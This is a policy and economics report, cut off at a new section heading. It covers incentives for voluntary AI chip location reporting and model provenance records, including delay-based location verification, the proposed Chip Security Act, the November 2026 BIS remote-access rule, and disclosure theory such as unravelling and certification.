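# Market Incentives for Voluntary AI Chip Location Reporting and Model Provenance Records

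## What is reported, who reports it, and what the law requires

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Many of the most advanced come from the American designer Nvidia. An AI model is stored as a set of files. Outsiders have trouble tracking both chips and models because a chip may pass through several resellers before it reaches a data centre, and anyone who downloads a published model can alter it and publish the result under another name.

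Two practices make AI chips and models easier to track. In *location reporting*, a chip's owner or operator tells someone else where the chip is, whether or not the recipient can check the claim. A *provenance record* is information attached to a model that identifies who made it, what earlier model it was made from (the *base model*) and what data was used. Some writers call it a provenance tag.

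Demand for location reports comes mainly from governments. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it wants to detect *diversion*, the movement of chips to a place or user their export authorisation does not cover. Demand for provenance records comes largely from companies that build on other people's models and want to know what went into them. The law mostly does not require anyone to supply either kind of information. Whether a company does so therefore depends on what it might gain, such as a better price, earlier delivery of scarce chips, an easier licence, or cheaper credit and insurance, and on what it would rather keep private.

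### Who knows where a chip is

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some buyers purchase directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which build the chips into complete machines. The rest go through a few large distributors (mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), which sell to many small resellers around the world. Big cloud providers, *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) and AI developers with their own data centres operate the chips, and their customers may rent many chips without ever seeing them.

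Information about chips is lost at each resale. US law requires exporters to file shipment details electronically before an export, and licence applications list quantities and end users. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that these filings show cumulative past shipments rather than what a given building holds today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, therefore has a fair idea of what left the country but a poor idea of where it is now.

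The seller also has little reason to find out where the chips are. Under current rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Warning signs create a duty to inquire, and BIS guidance forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding information. Still, a seller that asks its customers where the chips are takes on some legal risk, because the answers may give it that knowledge. Foreign resellers are liable too, but pursuing them usually requires help from their own governments.

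### Checking a location

Location reporting needs no special technology; a spreadsheet sent to the supplier would count. *Location verification* means technical or physical checks that a chip is where its owner claims. Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to do this. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly and intrusive, paper trails as weak because people forge documents, and video tours of a data centre as between the two. Another method, which nobody yet uses for export controls, is to pick chips at random and ask the owner to send them back at short notice. They give *delay-based location verification* their highest rating for effectiveness and their lowest for intrusiveness. This method times a chip's reply to a message to limit how far it can be from a known place.

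IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why the more familiar methods do not serve. Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but the signal is unreliable inside data centres. Locating a device by nearby phone masts or wifi routers is accurate to a few hundred metres in cities, but typically means adding an antenna to the chip. IAPS judges both too insecure for owners who have a strong reason to cheat. Timing is far cruder, with an error of anywhere from 10 to 1,000 kilometres, and probably needs no new hardware. It works like this:

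1. A *landmark*, which is a server at a known place, generates a random number, starts a clock and sends the number to the chip. This is the challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signed reply back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the maker's records. A valid signature shows that this particular chip replied, and the random number shows that it replied just now.
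4. The landmark turns the time into a maximum distance. No signal outruns light, and light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so at 200 kilometres per millisecond the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China, though it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. The chip is probably a good deal closer than the limit, because cables bend, and routers and signing take time. A slow reply is much less useful. At 40 milliseconds the limit is 4,000 kilometres, which covers both Singapore and Shenzhen, so the test can't show whether the chip is in China.

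Each landmark's reply places the chip within a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Fewer would be enough to check only whether a chip is outside a restricted country. IAPS treats this as a separate, easier problem that software alone could address soon and fairly cheaply.

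The signature in the third step is a simple case of *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and, in fuller versions, of the state of its software. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the method would expose neither the customer's work nor the chip's exact position. An owner with enough skill and money can falsify the measurements, so Avellar and Grunewald propose them as a first screen, with inspections to follow up anomalies. The method also measures only the chips that take part, which excludes those stored in warehouse crates and those whose owners have never connected them to the system.

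### What a model's record can contain, and what a signature adds

A provenance record is usually a short document or form that the publisher fills in. It can name the maker, the version and date, the base model, and how the publisher changed that model, for instance by further training, compression or merging it with another. It can also list the training data and licence terms. For example, a software firm might download a laboratory's model, train it further on clinical notes and sell the result to hospitals. A full record would name the laboratory's model as the base model and describe the notes. A hospital could then check whether the laboratory's licence permits medical use, and if someone later found a flaw in the base model, it would know that the product it bought might be affected. If the firm leaves out the base model, the hospital may never learn that there was one.

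In *model signing*, the publisher computes a digital fingerprint of each file, signs the list of fingerprints with a private key and publishes the signature. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints and check them against the signature with the matching public key. A match proves that whoever holds the private key signed these files and that they have not changed since.

A valid signature does not prove that the record is accurate. If the software firm names the wrong base model in its record and signs both the record and the model, the signature is still valid. It also does not prove that the signer trained the model, because anyone can sign a file they have downloaded. Nor does it show that the model is safe or lawful. A signature's value depends on knowing whose key made it. Once someone compresses the model or trains it further, the old signature no longer matches, and the new publisher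 decides whether to mention the model's history.

A chip's location is easier to verify than a model's ancestry, and this difference affects the incentives to report each. A chip carries a key that is very difficult to remove, and measuring signal delay can test its owner's claim about where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A model is a file, and whoever holds it can strip out any record it came with. Specialists can sometimes infer a model's ancestry by comparing its internal numbers with those of older models, but there is no quick, routine test.

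A watermark or signed label on a model's output, such as a picture, shows that it came from an AI system. In August 2026 AI Frontiers reported that new laws in the European Union and California require AI companies, and eventually camera makers, to sign the media their products generate. A company could fully comply with those laws without publishing anything about where its model came from.

### From market choice to mandate

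"Voluntary" covers a good deal of ground. The useful test is what happens to a company that declines to report.

| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | What refusal costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market choice | Nobody | Any extra business or better price that reporting would bring | A cloud company shows customers where its chips are, unasked |
| Supplier's condition (or a lender's, insurer's or buyer's) | A private company | That company's chips, loan, policy or contract | Nvidia's demand that neoclouds abroad install its Fleet Intelligence software |
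| Government licence or exemption | A government agency | The licence, or the easier route round it | US export exemptions that depend on monthly reports |
| Mandate | A legislature or regulator | Legal penalties | The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it |

The two middle rows are forms of *conditional access*, in which someone gives chips, licences or contracts only to those who report, or gives them better terms. A mandate is a legal duty to report, which a company cannot avoid by taking its business elsewhere.

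The steps are not evenly spaced. A neocloud that could not stay in business without Nvidia's chips has little choice but to accept Nvidia's conditions, though no law compels it, while a licence exemption that few exporters need may have almost no effect. The same technique can also fall at different points on the scale. Avellar and Grunewald note that an exporter could carry out the same check voluntarily or because BIS made it a condition of export.

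### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for a mandate is not yet law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Supporters then set out to attach it to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

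That route is nearly complete. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the Act into the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, which is less certain than usual this year. The House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's, according to Gungor and Guldogan's *US House passes defense authorization bill* (2026). On December 5, twelve senators were still asking for the removal of unrelated provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If the package fails before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the sponsors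 will have to start again.

The likely content is clear in outline from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June; Eastland's sources described the changes made since to the measures in the package as minimal. Within a year of enactment the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checking for illegal diversion, and the amendment lists several that would qualify:

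- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic written confirmation, from an American company or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips;
- location verification by timed messages from a landmark server;
- any other method that the department finds convincing.

Under the second option, an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad might comply through signed statements alone, without any chip having to respond to a challenge. (The amendment calls these statements "attestations", but they are not cryptographic attestations.) Even with the Act in force, delay-based verification could therefore remain a choice for companies or a requirement imposed by suppliers.

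The amendment also rules out any requirement for a kill switch, geofencing that hinders a chip's functions, or physical changes to hardware. The department could waive the whole scheme if it judged the burden on American competitiveness too great. The scheme would not apply to chips inside the United States.

Some duties have also weakened as the bill was revised. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the deadline for the basic requirement moved from 180 days in the 2025 bill to one year in the committee's text of March 2026. The March text required the department to write a rule making companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but under Huizenga's June text the rule "may include" such a duty. Both texts allow but do not require the department to keep a register of every exported chip's location and end user.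 If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the first binding requirement could come as late as December 2027.

The Act also offers the prospect of looser export controls. The original bill, published by Rep. Huizenga's office as the *Chip Security Act* (2025), argued that better detection would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text requires the department to report on whether to relax controls for chips that carry the mechanisms.

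Industry opposition has mostly concerned feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical discussions that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed his account from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Because this is one legislator's recollection, with nothing in writing, Nvidia's announcement on November 30 that neoclouds abroad must install software able to track its processors is better evidence. The announcement makes the infeasibility argument hard to sustain, at least for Nvidia.

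### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A second measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

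The rule addresses a gap that location checks cannot close, because a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without the chips ever moving. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice. It also notes that BIS had lobbied for a statute granting such authority, which gives opponents an argument that the agency lacked it.

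Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

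Two provisions create something like a reporting duty. The exporter must obtain enough information from a foreign data centre to show how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This presumption is a strong incentive to disclose, but not a direct order.

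The other provision concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as carrying a high risk of diversion. Advanced chips bound for these countries now need a licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), to use that exception the parties must file monthly reports on who took part in each transaction, what they shipped and how much computing power it represents. These reports cover transactions and do not track where the chips are over time.

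The same rule removed a scheme that came closer to one. Until November, approved foreign data centres could qualify as "validated end users" and receive chips more easily. Avellar and Grunewald note that in return they had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Holland & Knight lists the scheme among the provisions BIS removed when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan.

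Other governments may act sooner than Congress. The Vanguard USA reported in November that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

### Documentation duties for AI models

The law requires even less for models. No federal statute in the United States requires a developer to attach a provenance record to a model or to sign its files. The AI Diffusion Rule placed an export control on the weights (the numbers that define a model) of certain advanced models, but the control was never enforced and the November rule deleted it. The control restricted where the weights could go and did not require a record of where they came from.

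Some laws require developers to document training. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, and to publish a summary of their training data. Providers of most freely licensed open models are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still publish the summary. Neither law requires a cryptographic signature.

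Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Further training on a specialised data set normally uses a tiny fraction of that, so most companies that adapt models don't take on these duties. They need not name the base model unless its licence, the hosting site or a customer requires it.

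## Theory of voluntary disclosure and laboratory tests of it

When no law compels reporting, an owner weighs what it would gain against what it would give up. For a company that owns AI chips, the choice fits on one line. The company reports if

B + D + A > C + L + M

- B is the operating benefit, such as early warning of failing chips or an accurate inventory.
- D is the discount the company gets on chips, or the premium its own customers pay because it reports.
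- A is the value of better access to scarce chips, licences or loans.
- C is the running cost of the software and staff.
- L is the loss of privacy, meaning what it is worth to the company to keep the place, size and use of its installation to itself.
- M is the expected gain from staying free to move or hide the chips: the chance that the company will want to do so, multiplied by what it would then make.

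The same condition applies to a company that publishes an AI model, where M is the gain from being free to hide the base model or the training data.

M matters most in this example, which uses invented figures. Suppose that reporting brings an owner total benefits of $300 a year per chip and costs $120 in running expenses and lost privacy. An ordinary cloud company sees a 2% chance that it will want to sell the chip quickly with no questions asked, at an extra gain of $2,000. Its M is $40, so it reports. A reseller that sees a 50% chance of sending the chip to China, at an extra gain of $10,000, has an M of $5,000, so it would report only if the rewards exceeded $5,120. Whoever pays the rewards cannot tell the two companies apart in advance, so they would have to offer that much for every chip to get the reseller to report.

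In economics, *adverse selection* occurs when one side of a deal knows something the other does not, and terms offered to everyone attract the wrong participants. Modest rewards for location reporting will mostly attract owners who had no plans to move their chips.

The rewards for disclosure are not fixed, however, because customers, lenders and suppliers decide how to treat a company partly by what they infer from its silence. If they assume the worst, staying silent hurts the company even when nobody has set up a reward scheme.

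### How silence unravels

Two economists published this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose each owner has a quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay exactly what they believe it to be. For a chip owner, quality might be how confident a lender can be that the chips will stay where they are. Owners can prove their quality at no cost or say nothing, but they cannot lie.

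1. If nobody reports, buyers pay everyone the average, 50.
2. An owner of quality 80 can do better by proving it. So can everyone above 50, and they all report.
3. Buyers now realise that the silent owners lie between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, and pay them 25. Everyone between 25 and 50 reports.
4. The average of the silent group falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only the very worst owners have no reason to speak.

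As long as the members of a silent group differ in quality, the best of them is better than the group's average, so it gains by reporting. Members therefore keep reporting until those still silent all have the same quality. This process is known as *unravelling*.

Grossman's example is a seller of closed boxes that might each hold from zero to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could truthfully have promised "at least three". This result does not depend on competition among sellers. Grossman chose the hardest case, a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, and found that even that seller discloses everything.

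In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several facts about a product and can withhold any of them. The buyer assumes that any missing fact is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". But when the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones and leaves out the rest. A publisher can use the same tactic with a long provenance record, filling in the flattering fields and trusting that few readers will look for the blanks.

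Both arguments need strong assumptions. Milgrom assumes that a salesman can conceal information but never misreport it, and that the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a statement after the sale at no cost, as with the weight of a diamond. Where checking costs too much, Grossman shows that a warranty can reveal quality instead. A car maker that cannot easily prove it built a car well can promise to repair it, and buyers distrust a maker that offers less than full cover. A model publisher that cannot prove where its training data came from could likewise offer to pay a customer's legal costs if someone sues over that data.

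### What a cost of reporting changes

Reporting usually costs something, and even a small cost stops the unravelling. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) analysed costly disclosure, and Robert Verrecchia published the standard model a year later. As Zhu describes that model in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a manager who discloses a figure reduces the firm's value by a fixed amount c because competitors learn from it, so the manager withholds every figure below some threshold.

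The lecture slides of Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the threshold in a simple form. Call it T. An owner exactly at the threshold gains nothing by switching, so what it gets by reporting, T − c, must equal what buyers pay silent owners, which is the average quality of everyone below T:

T − c = average quality of owners below T

With quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average of those below T is T/2. Take a reporting cost of 10:

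T − 10 = T/2, so T/2 = 10 and T = 20.

The lowest-quality 20% of owners stay silent, and buyers pay each of them 10. An owner of quality 20 gets 10 whether or not they report. An owner of quality 30 gets 20 by reporting and only 10 by staying silent.

Repeating the steps of the unravelling argument gives the same answer. If buyers start by paying silent owners 50, only those above 60 report, because they must also recover the cost. The average among silent owners then falls to 30, so everyone above 40 reports. The threshold continues to fall, to 30, 25, 22.5 and so on, approaching 20. If the cost were 50 or more, nobody would report.

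Reporting leaves owners as a group worse off. The 80% who report have an average quality of 60 and keep 50 after the cost of reporting. The silent 20% get 10. Owners therefore average 42, compared with 50 if nobody reported. Smith points out that the firm would prefer to commit to never disclosing. Good owners report only so that buyers do not take them for bad ones, and the money they gain is lost by owners who stay silent.

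Jovanovic concluded from this kind of reasoning that markets produce more disclosure than society needs and that a government should subsidise sales made without it, but cautioned in the abstract that the result may depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. Smith gives another reason for caution, which is that whether disclosure wastes resources depends on what the cost consists of. If an owner loses because a rival learns something useful, the rival gains, and society may be better off overall.

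The calculation so far assumes that every buyer sees through silence. Suppose instead that 30% of buyers naively take a silent owner to be of average quality and offer 50, while the other 70% reason correctly and offer T/2. If a silent owner receives the average of these offers, the price of silence is

0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × T/2 = 15 + 0.35T.

Setting that equal to T − 10 gives 0.65T = 25, so T is about 38.5. About 38% of owners now stay silent, and each receives about 28 instead of 10. The table shows the share of silent owners for other combinations.

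| Share of buyers who take silence to mean average quality | Reporting costs nothing | Reporting costs 10 | Reporting costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% | 38% | 54% |
| 50% | 33% | 47% | 60% |
| All | 50% | 60% | 70% |

A reward for reporting offsets the cost of reporting. With fully sceptical buyers and a cost of 10, a payment of 5 to each owner who reports cuts the share of owners who do not report from 20% to 10%. With a payment of 10, every owner reports.

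That is too optimistic for chips. Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that the cost of disclosure should depend on the firm's value. With chips it plainly does, because the owners whose chips are most likely to end up somewhere they should not be lose most by reporting. Suppose the cost rises steadily from 10 for the best owners to 30 for the worst. The cost to an owner of quality T is then 30 − 0.2T, and the threshold solves T − (30 − 0.2T) = T/2, which gives about 43. About 43% of owners therefore stay silent even though every buyer is sceptical. The payment of 10 that removed silence in the simpler case still leaves about 29% silent.

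### Laboratory tests

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a two-player game to test whether people reason as the theory requires. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or leaves the message blank. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one.

If receivers guessed 3, the average, after every blank message, senders with a 1 or a 2 would gain by staying silent. But a receiver who realises this should guess 1.5 after a blank. Senders with a 2 then gain by reporting, and only senders with a 1 still gain by staying silent. A receiver who follows this reasoning through should therefore read a blank message as a 1.

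The players did not reach full disclosure. Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender reported nothing. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. Senders who expected generous guesses withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate. This suggests they withheld because they understood that receivers would guess too high, which made withholding profitable.

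For chips and models, disclosure therefore depends mainly on how buyers and lenders treat silence. Telling owners that silence looks bad will achieve little while the people they deal with don't see it that way. Owners have more reason to disclose if a lender charges silent companies a higher rate or a customer rejects models with blank records.

Jin and colleagues found that many receivers were too trusting *in the absence of repeated feedback*. Receivers who learn after every guess what the sender withheld may become more suspicious. Buyers of computing power and AI models rarely get such feedback. A customer who rented chips from a company that later diverted some of them may never hear of it, and a firm that built on a model with a blank record may use it for years without learning what its base model was. Buyers in these markets therefore probably behave more like the trusting receivers,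 though large lenders and Nvidia itself see many more cases than an ordinary customer does.

The experiment isolates one mechanism. Its senders had no trade secrets, no customer privacy to protect and no future dealings with the same receiver. Evidence from company accounts partly points the other way. Smith reports that managers often announce bad news, and cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) that standard models cannot explain how often. Likely reasons include a wish to seem forthcoming over many years and a fear of lawsuits from shareholders who learn too late. A neocloud that has to renew its loans and chip orders every year has a reputation to protect, while a small reseller that trades under a new name each season does not.

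### When the owner may not know

Unravelling also stops if some owners have nothing to report. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Smith works through, a certain share of managers have no information and cannot prove it. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding something, so they pay a price between what they would pay in each case. Managers with bad news therefore stay silent along with the uninformed ones.

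Suppose that reporting is free and that 30% of owners do not know their quality. Buyers of a silent asset must then average the 30% who are ignorant, whose quality averages 50, with the informed owners below the threshold. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, the condition reduces to

0.3T + 0.0035T² = 15,

and T comes to about 35. So 35% of the owners who do know stay silent, and together with the ignorant ones they make up about 55% of the market. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, likewise found that unravelling fails once the receiver is unsure what the sender knows.

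This kind of ignorance is common among people who publish AI models. Someone who trains a downloaded model further knows which model they downloaded, but may not know what data its original maker used or whether that maker had started from someone else's work. A blank field for training data is therefore weak evidence of concealment, weaker than a blank field for the base model.

A reseller that has already passed its chips on can claim not to know where they are, unlike a company that runs its own data centre. As the previous section described, current export rules give sellers a reason not to ask. The more innocent explanations there are for a chip owner's silence, the less anyone can infer from it.

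### Benefits that go to others

In the models above, whoever values the information pays the owner for it, but much of the value of a location report goes to people who pay the owner nothing. A government learns where chips are not being smuggled and can send its investigators elsewhere. If enough chips report, smugglers find it harder to buy any, which helps every honest seller, including those that do not report. Economists call this effect on third parties an *externality*. In a well-known example, hidden car trackers can deter thieves from stealing cars that do not have one.

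Suppose that reporting costs a company $100 a chip, brings it $60 and saves the government $200 in enforcement. The company refuses, although everyone together would be $160 better off if it agreed. A payment of slightly more than $40 a chip would change its mind. The main economic case for public rewards is that owners report too little when outsiders benefit and do not pay. Jovanovic makes the opposite case, that owners may report too much, for information that buyers want for themselves.

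The threat of a law can take the place of a payment as an incentive for firms to act voluntarily. If a firm expects a law to cost it $10 million and thinks the law has a 40% chance of passing, it should accept any voluntary arrangement that would prevent the law for less than $4 million. Segerson and Miceli built a model on this logic in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and developed the subject in a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). They found that with a single firm and a regulator, some voluntary agreement always leaves both sides better off, and the firm generally does more when the law is more likely to pass. With several firms, an agreement is less likely because firms can free-ride, leaving the effort to others while sharing the benefit.

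*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical polluting firms. Each emits 10 units and makes a profit of $100. The cost of cutting emissions, in dollars, is the square of the number of units cut, so a cut of 2 units costs $4 and a cut of 4 units costs $16. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms do not do this voluntarily, the regulator will tax both firms $4 per unit emitted, which would reduce each firm's profit to $64. The table lists firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

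| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 takes part** | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If firm 2 takes part, firm 1 gets $100 by staying out and $96 by joining. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 gets $84 by cutting 4 units alone and $64 by staying out too. So exactly one firm volunteers and the other free rides. The regulator still reaches its target and both firms avoid the tax, but the cuts cost $16 instead of the $8 they would cost if split equally. Dawson and Segerson show that this result extends to a whole industry, where some firms volunteer and others stay out.

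If the regulator sets a harder target of 12 units of emissions, a lone volunteer must cut 8 units, which costs $64 and leaves it with $36, the same as under the tax. Neither firm then gains by volunteering alone, so both staying out becomes a stable outcome too.

The pollution example is too hopeful a guide to chip reporting. One firm can make up for another's emissions by cutting more of its own, because a tonne of pollution does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a cloud company that reports all its own chips does nothing to locate a reseller's. Volunteers could therefore report most of the world's chips and still miss those that worry the government. A voluntary scheme could satisfy Congress only if legislators judged it by how many chips it covered, or if the volunteers could press others to join, for example by refusing to sell to companies that would not report.

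Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that a government may offer a voluntary programme, with some technical help and good publicity, because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. The usual models, such as Segerson and Miceli's, instead treat such a programme as a cheap way to avoid a law that would otherwise come. On Lyon's view, a voluntary scheme can be a sign that the threat of regulation is weak, and firms then have little reason to do more than join in name.

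While the industry association could still hope to stop the Chip Security Act by calling tracking infeasible, its members had a reason not to build a working system, which would have undercut that argument. By December 2026 the bill was so close to passing that voluntary action could hardly prevent it. Companies can still influence the form of the requirement, because the Commerce Department may choose among several mechanisms, and a company with a system already in use can offer it as proof of what works.

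### What a certifier gains by revealing little

An intermediary with its own interests usually checks an owner's claim and issues a certificate to buyers. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, yet can keep a large share of the surplus.

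For example, suppose the owners again range in quality from 0 to 100, and a certifier passes everyone. Buyers assume that an owner without a certificate is the worst possible and pay it nothing. An owner with a certificate gets the average, 50, because the certificate doesn't distinguish between owners. Any owner will therefore pay up to 50 for a certificate, so the certifier can charge almost 50, sell to everyone and take nearly all the value while telling buyers nothing new. Competition among certifiers can prevent this, and Lizzeri found that it may lead to full disclosure.

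A chip maker that ran the only accepted tracking system would be in a similar position. Its badge might show only that an owner had installed the software. If lenders and licensing officials treated owners without the badge as suspect, owners would want it regardless of how much the chip maker checked.

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, show that a less informative test can leave the market better informed, because more sellers take it and publish the result. In their model, a monopoly certifier's customers do not know their own quality until they pay for a test. The certifier earns most by selling a test that sellers value highly, at a fee so high that only some of them buy it. The paper compares credit ratings, which use about twenty grades and cover only about half of US municipal bonds, with the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, which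 has very few grades and covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. Credit ratings and appliance labels differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the theory but does not test it.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen reach a similar result in *Coarse Grades* for a certifier that wants only to inform the public. As Asseyer and Weksler summarise it, the best design gives one grade to everything below a cut-off and reports exact values above it. Sellers of middling quality join because they share a grade with slightly better ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen contrast the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product meets a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives exact energy use.

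Coarse location reports help as long as they still show whether a chip is in a restricted country. An honest owner gives up much less privacy by reporting that a chip is somewhere outside the restricted countries than by reporting a street address, so L is lower. An owner whose chip is in China could not truthfully make even the vaguer report. A scheme that dropped this information to attract more members would be useless, however many joined.

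### Assumptions that fit chips and models badly

The theory assumes that owners either tell the truth or say nothing. Delay-based location verification comes close to ensuring this for chips, but a spreadsheet of addresses does not, and model publishers face no comparable check. Buyers who know that publishers can lie will pay little extra for any record, so honest publishers lose their reason to write one and unravelling never starts.

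The theory also assumes that buyers notice when a seller discloses nothing. Nvidia knows which chips it has made and could see which ones never report their location. A company renting computing power sees only a website and a price, so it has to ask whether the chips report. Anyone can see that a model's provenance record is empty, but a record that omits one ancestor model looks complete.

Full disclosure also requires buyers to agree on what counts as good. *Private disclosure* (de Meza, 1984) showed that a truthful monopolist never withholds socially valuable information if its customers all think alike, but may reveal too little if they rank products differently. A European hospital may want its computing done in Europe while another customer prefers the cheapest site, so buyers have no single worst location to assume when a seller stays silent. Export control supplies a common ranking,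 because officials enforcing the US rules, wherever they are, regard a chip in a restricted country as worse than one outside. Buyers share no such ranking for much of what a provenance record contains. For example, some companies avoid models adapted from Chinese ones, while others choose them for their price and open licences.

A firm's choice to disclose also depends on how competitors will react. Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors from news that attracts them. Announcing a lower production cost pleases investors and leads competitors to cut back, but reporting strong demand in a new region may draw competitors in. A cloud company's report that it has filled a large site in Johor, Malaysia, can attract competitors if they see it, and so can a detailed account of which data made a model better. How much a report harms the owner therefore depends on who receives it. Telling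 a supplier in confidence may do little harm, unless the supplier also invests in the owner's competitors.

Finally, the unravelling argument assumes that buyers pay for the quality being disclosed, such as 80 for a quality of 80. The people who rent AI chips mostly want speed, reliability and a low price, and the risk that a chip might one day be smuggled doesn't affect how well it computes. The parties that worry about diversion are BIS and its counterparts abroad, sellers that fear liability, and lenders whose collateral could disappear. If those parties attach no consequences to silence, an honest owner has only the operating benefits of disclosure to weigh against its costs.

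## Field studies of voluntary tracking and certification in other markets

Car insurers, customs officials and trade associations have offered rewards for voluntary tracking or certification since the 1980s. Economists and government auditors have measured who accepted them and, less often, whether anything improved. The closest case to tracking AI chips is the use of hidden trackers in cars.

### Hidden trackers in American cars

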